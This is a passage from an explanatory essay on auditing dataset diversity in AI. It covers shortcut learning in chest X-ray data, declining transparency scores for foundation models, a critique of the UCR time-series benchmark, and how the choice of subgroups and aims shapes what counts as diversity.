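Auditors could have spotted the risk of this shortcut by counting pneumothorax cases for each scanner, instead of only counting scanners. Curators could then have looked for more patients with pneumothorax among the Imaging Dynamics images. But auditors can only check combinations of recorded attributes, and the metadata did not include the scanner's image-processing software, which the resident said changes the texture of an X-ray.

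### Data that outsiders cannot inspect

Auditors tend to study datasets they can obtain, so their findings may not apply to private ones. Onuoha and colleagues, for instance, excluded a dataset of video-game chat because Ubisoft had not released it. The training data of most leading AI models is also private.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the companies fell into three clusters, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest, at 95.

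The fall does not necessarily mean that every company became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the index uses 100 indicators, and that some were added and several others made stricter in 2025. The 2025 index also covers 13 companies, four scored for the first time. A fair measure of the trend would compare the same companies on the same indicators. The low 2025 scores are better evidence than the fall because they don't depend on a comparison between years.

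A high score would not show that a company's data is diverse, because a company could score well by fully describing a narrow dataset. The total also covers subjects such as risk mitigation and economic impact, so a company could do well overall while disclosing little about its data.

Researchers can still test a closed model from outside, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in *Gender Shades*. For someone deciding whether to use a system, such a test may be more useful than a list of its training data. But it can't establish the cause of a failure, which might be missing data, poor labels or the way the developer trained the model. Developers could give independent auditors confidential access, in addition to publishing the summaries that EU and Californian law now require. The public would then have to trust the auditors' conclusions.

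### Diversity for what purpose?

A benchmark can contain varied datasets and still test the wrong tasks. The UCR archive is the standard benchmark for classifying time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or electricity use. Its 128 datasets come from fields as different as medicine and industry. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traces each dataset to its origin and compares the archive's task with the purpose of the original study.

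The title refers to recordings of airway pressure in pigs. The original researchers wanted to know whether the recordings could reveal internal bleeding before it became critical, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording. Swelam and colleagues judged that 52 of the 128 datasets pose no real prediction problem. In another dataset, for example, the task is to determine whether a day's electricity demand in Italy is from the warmer or the colder half of the year, which anyone with the data could read from the date.

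The other 76 datasets pose a real problem to solve, but only 38 of them are measurements over time. The remaining 38 are sequences of another kind, such as the light a substance absorbs at each wavelength. The archive therefore has 76 suitable datasets for testing methods on sequences in general, but only 38 for testing them on time series. Swelam and colleagues still consider the archive reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they object to treating a high score as evidence that a method is ready for practical use.

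An auditor's choice of groups can also reverse a conclusion. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) points out that the way researchers define subgroups determines which variation they can see. Suppose the road-sign company replaces a benchmark of 900 daytime and 100 night-time pictures with one that has 500 of each, and also improves its model.

| | Daytime accuracy | Night-time accuracy | Overall accuracy |
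|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old benchmark | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| New model, new benchmark | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |

The new model is better by day and by night, but its overall score is lower because the new benchmark has more of the difficult pictures. An auditor who grouped the pictures by city instead of time of day might conclude that the model had got worse.

A diversity audit cannot establish from the data alone which groups to use. People differ in age, accent, eye colour and many other ways, and a dataset cannot be balanced for all of them. An experiment like the one by Alloula and colleagues can help identify differences that affect a model's accuracy. Deciding which differences ought to count also requires a judgement about who will use the system and what would be unfair to them. Maghool and Ceravolo similarly consider bias meaningful only in relation to a stated goal or reference.

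The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar, whose work Estève and colleagues draw on, makes a similar argument about conservation. Conservationists cannot protect everything, and what they choose to protect depends on whether they value species for their own sake or for uses such as food and medicine. Each aim calls for a different measure of diversity. Likewise, a curator who wants a translation system to serve every language community equally might count languages, while one who wants the highest average accuracy might give more weight to the languages with the most speakers.

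Sarkar also warns against endorsing diversity in general, because it can conflict with other aims. Estève and colleagues describe several such conflicts in language processing. Programs that write more varied text often write worse text, or stray further from their source. Users welcome variety in a story, but want the same correct answer to a factual question each time. Making machine-written text as varied as human writing could also make bots harder to detect on social media.

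Most of these conflicts concern what a model writes rather than the data used to train or test it. Varied data doesn't have to make a model less precise, since a dataset can include a thousand differently worded questions that each have one correct answer. The conflict is more direct when variety depends on collecting data about people. Rolf and colleagues note that targeted collection can place an undue burden of surveillance on a group or bypass its consent. If members of an under-represented group refuse to take part, a curator who respects their decision will have a less diverse dataset.
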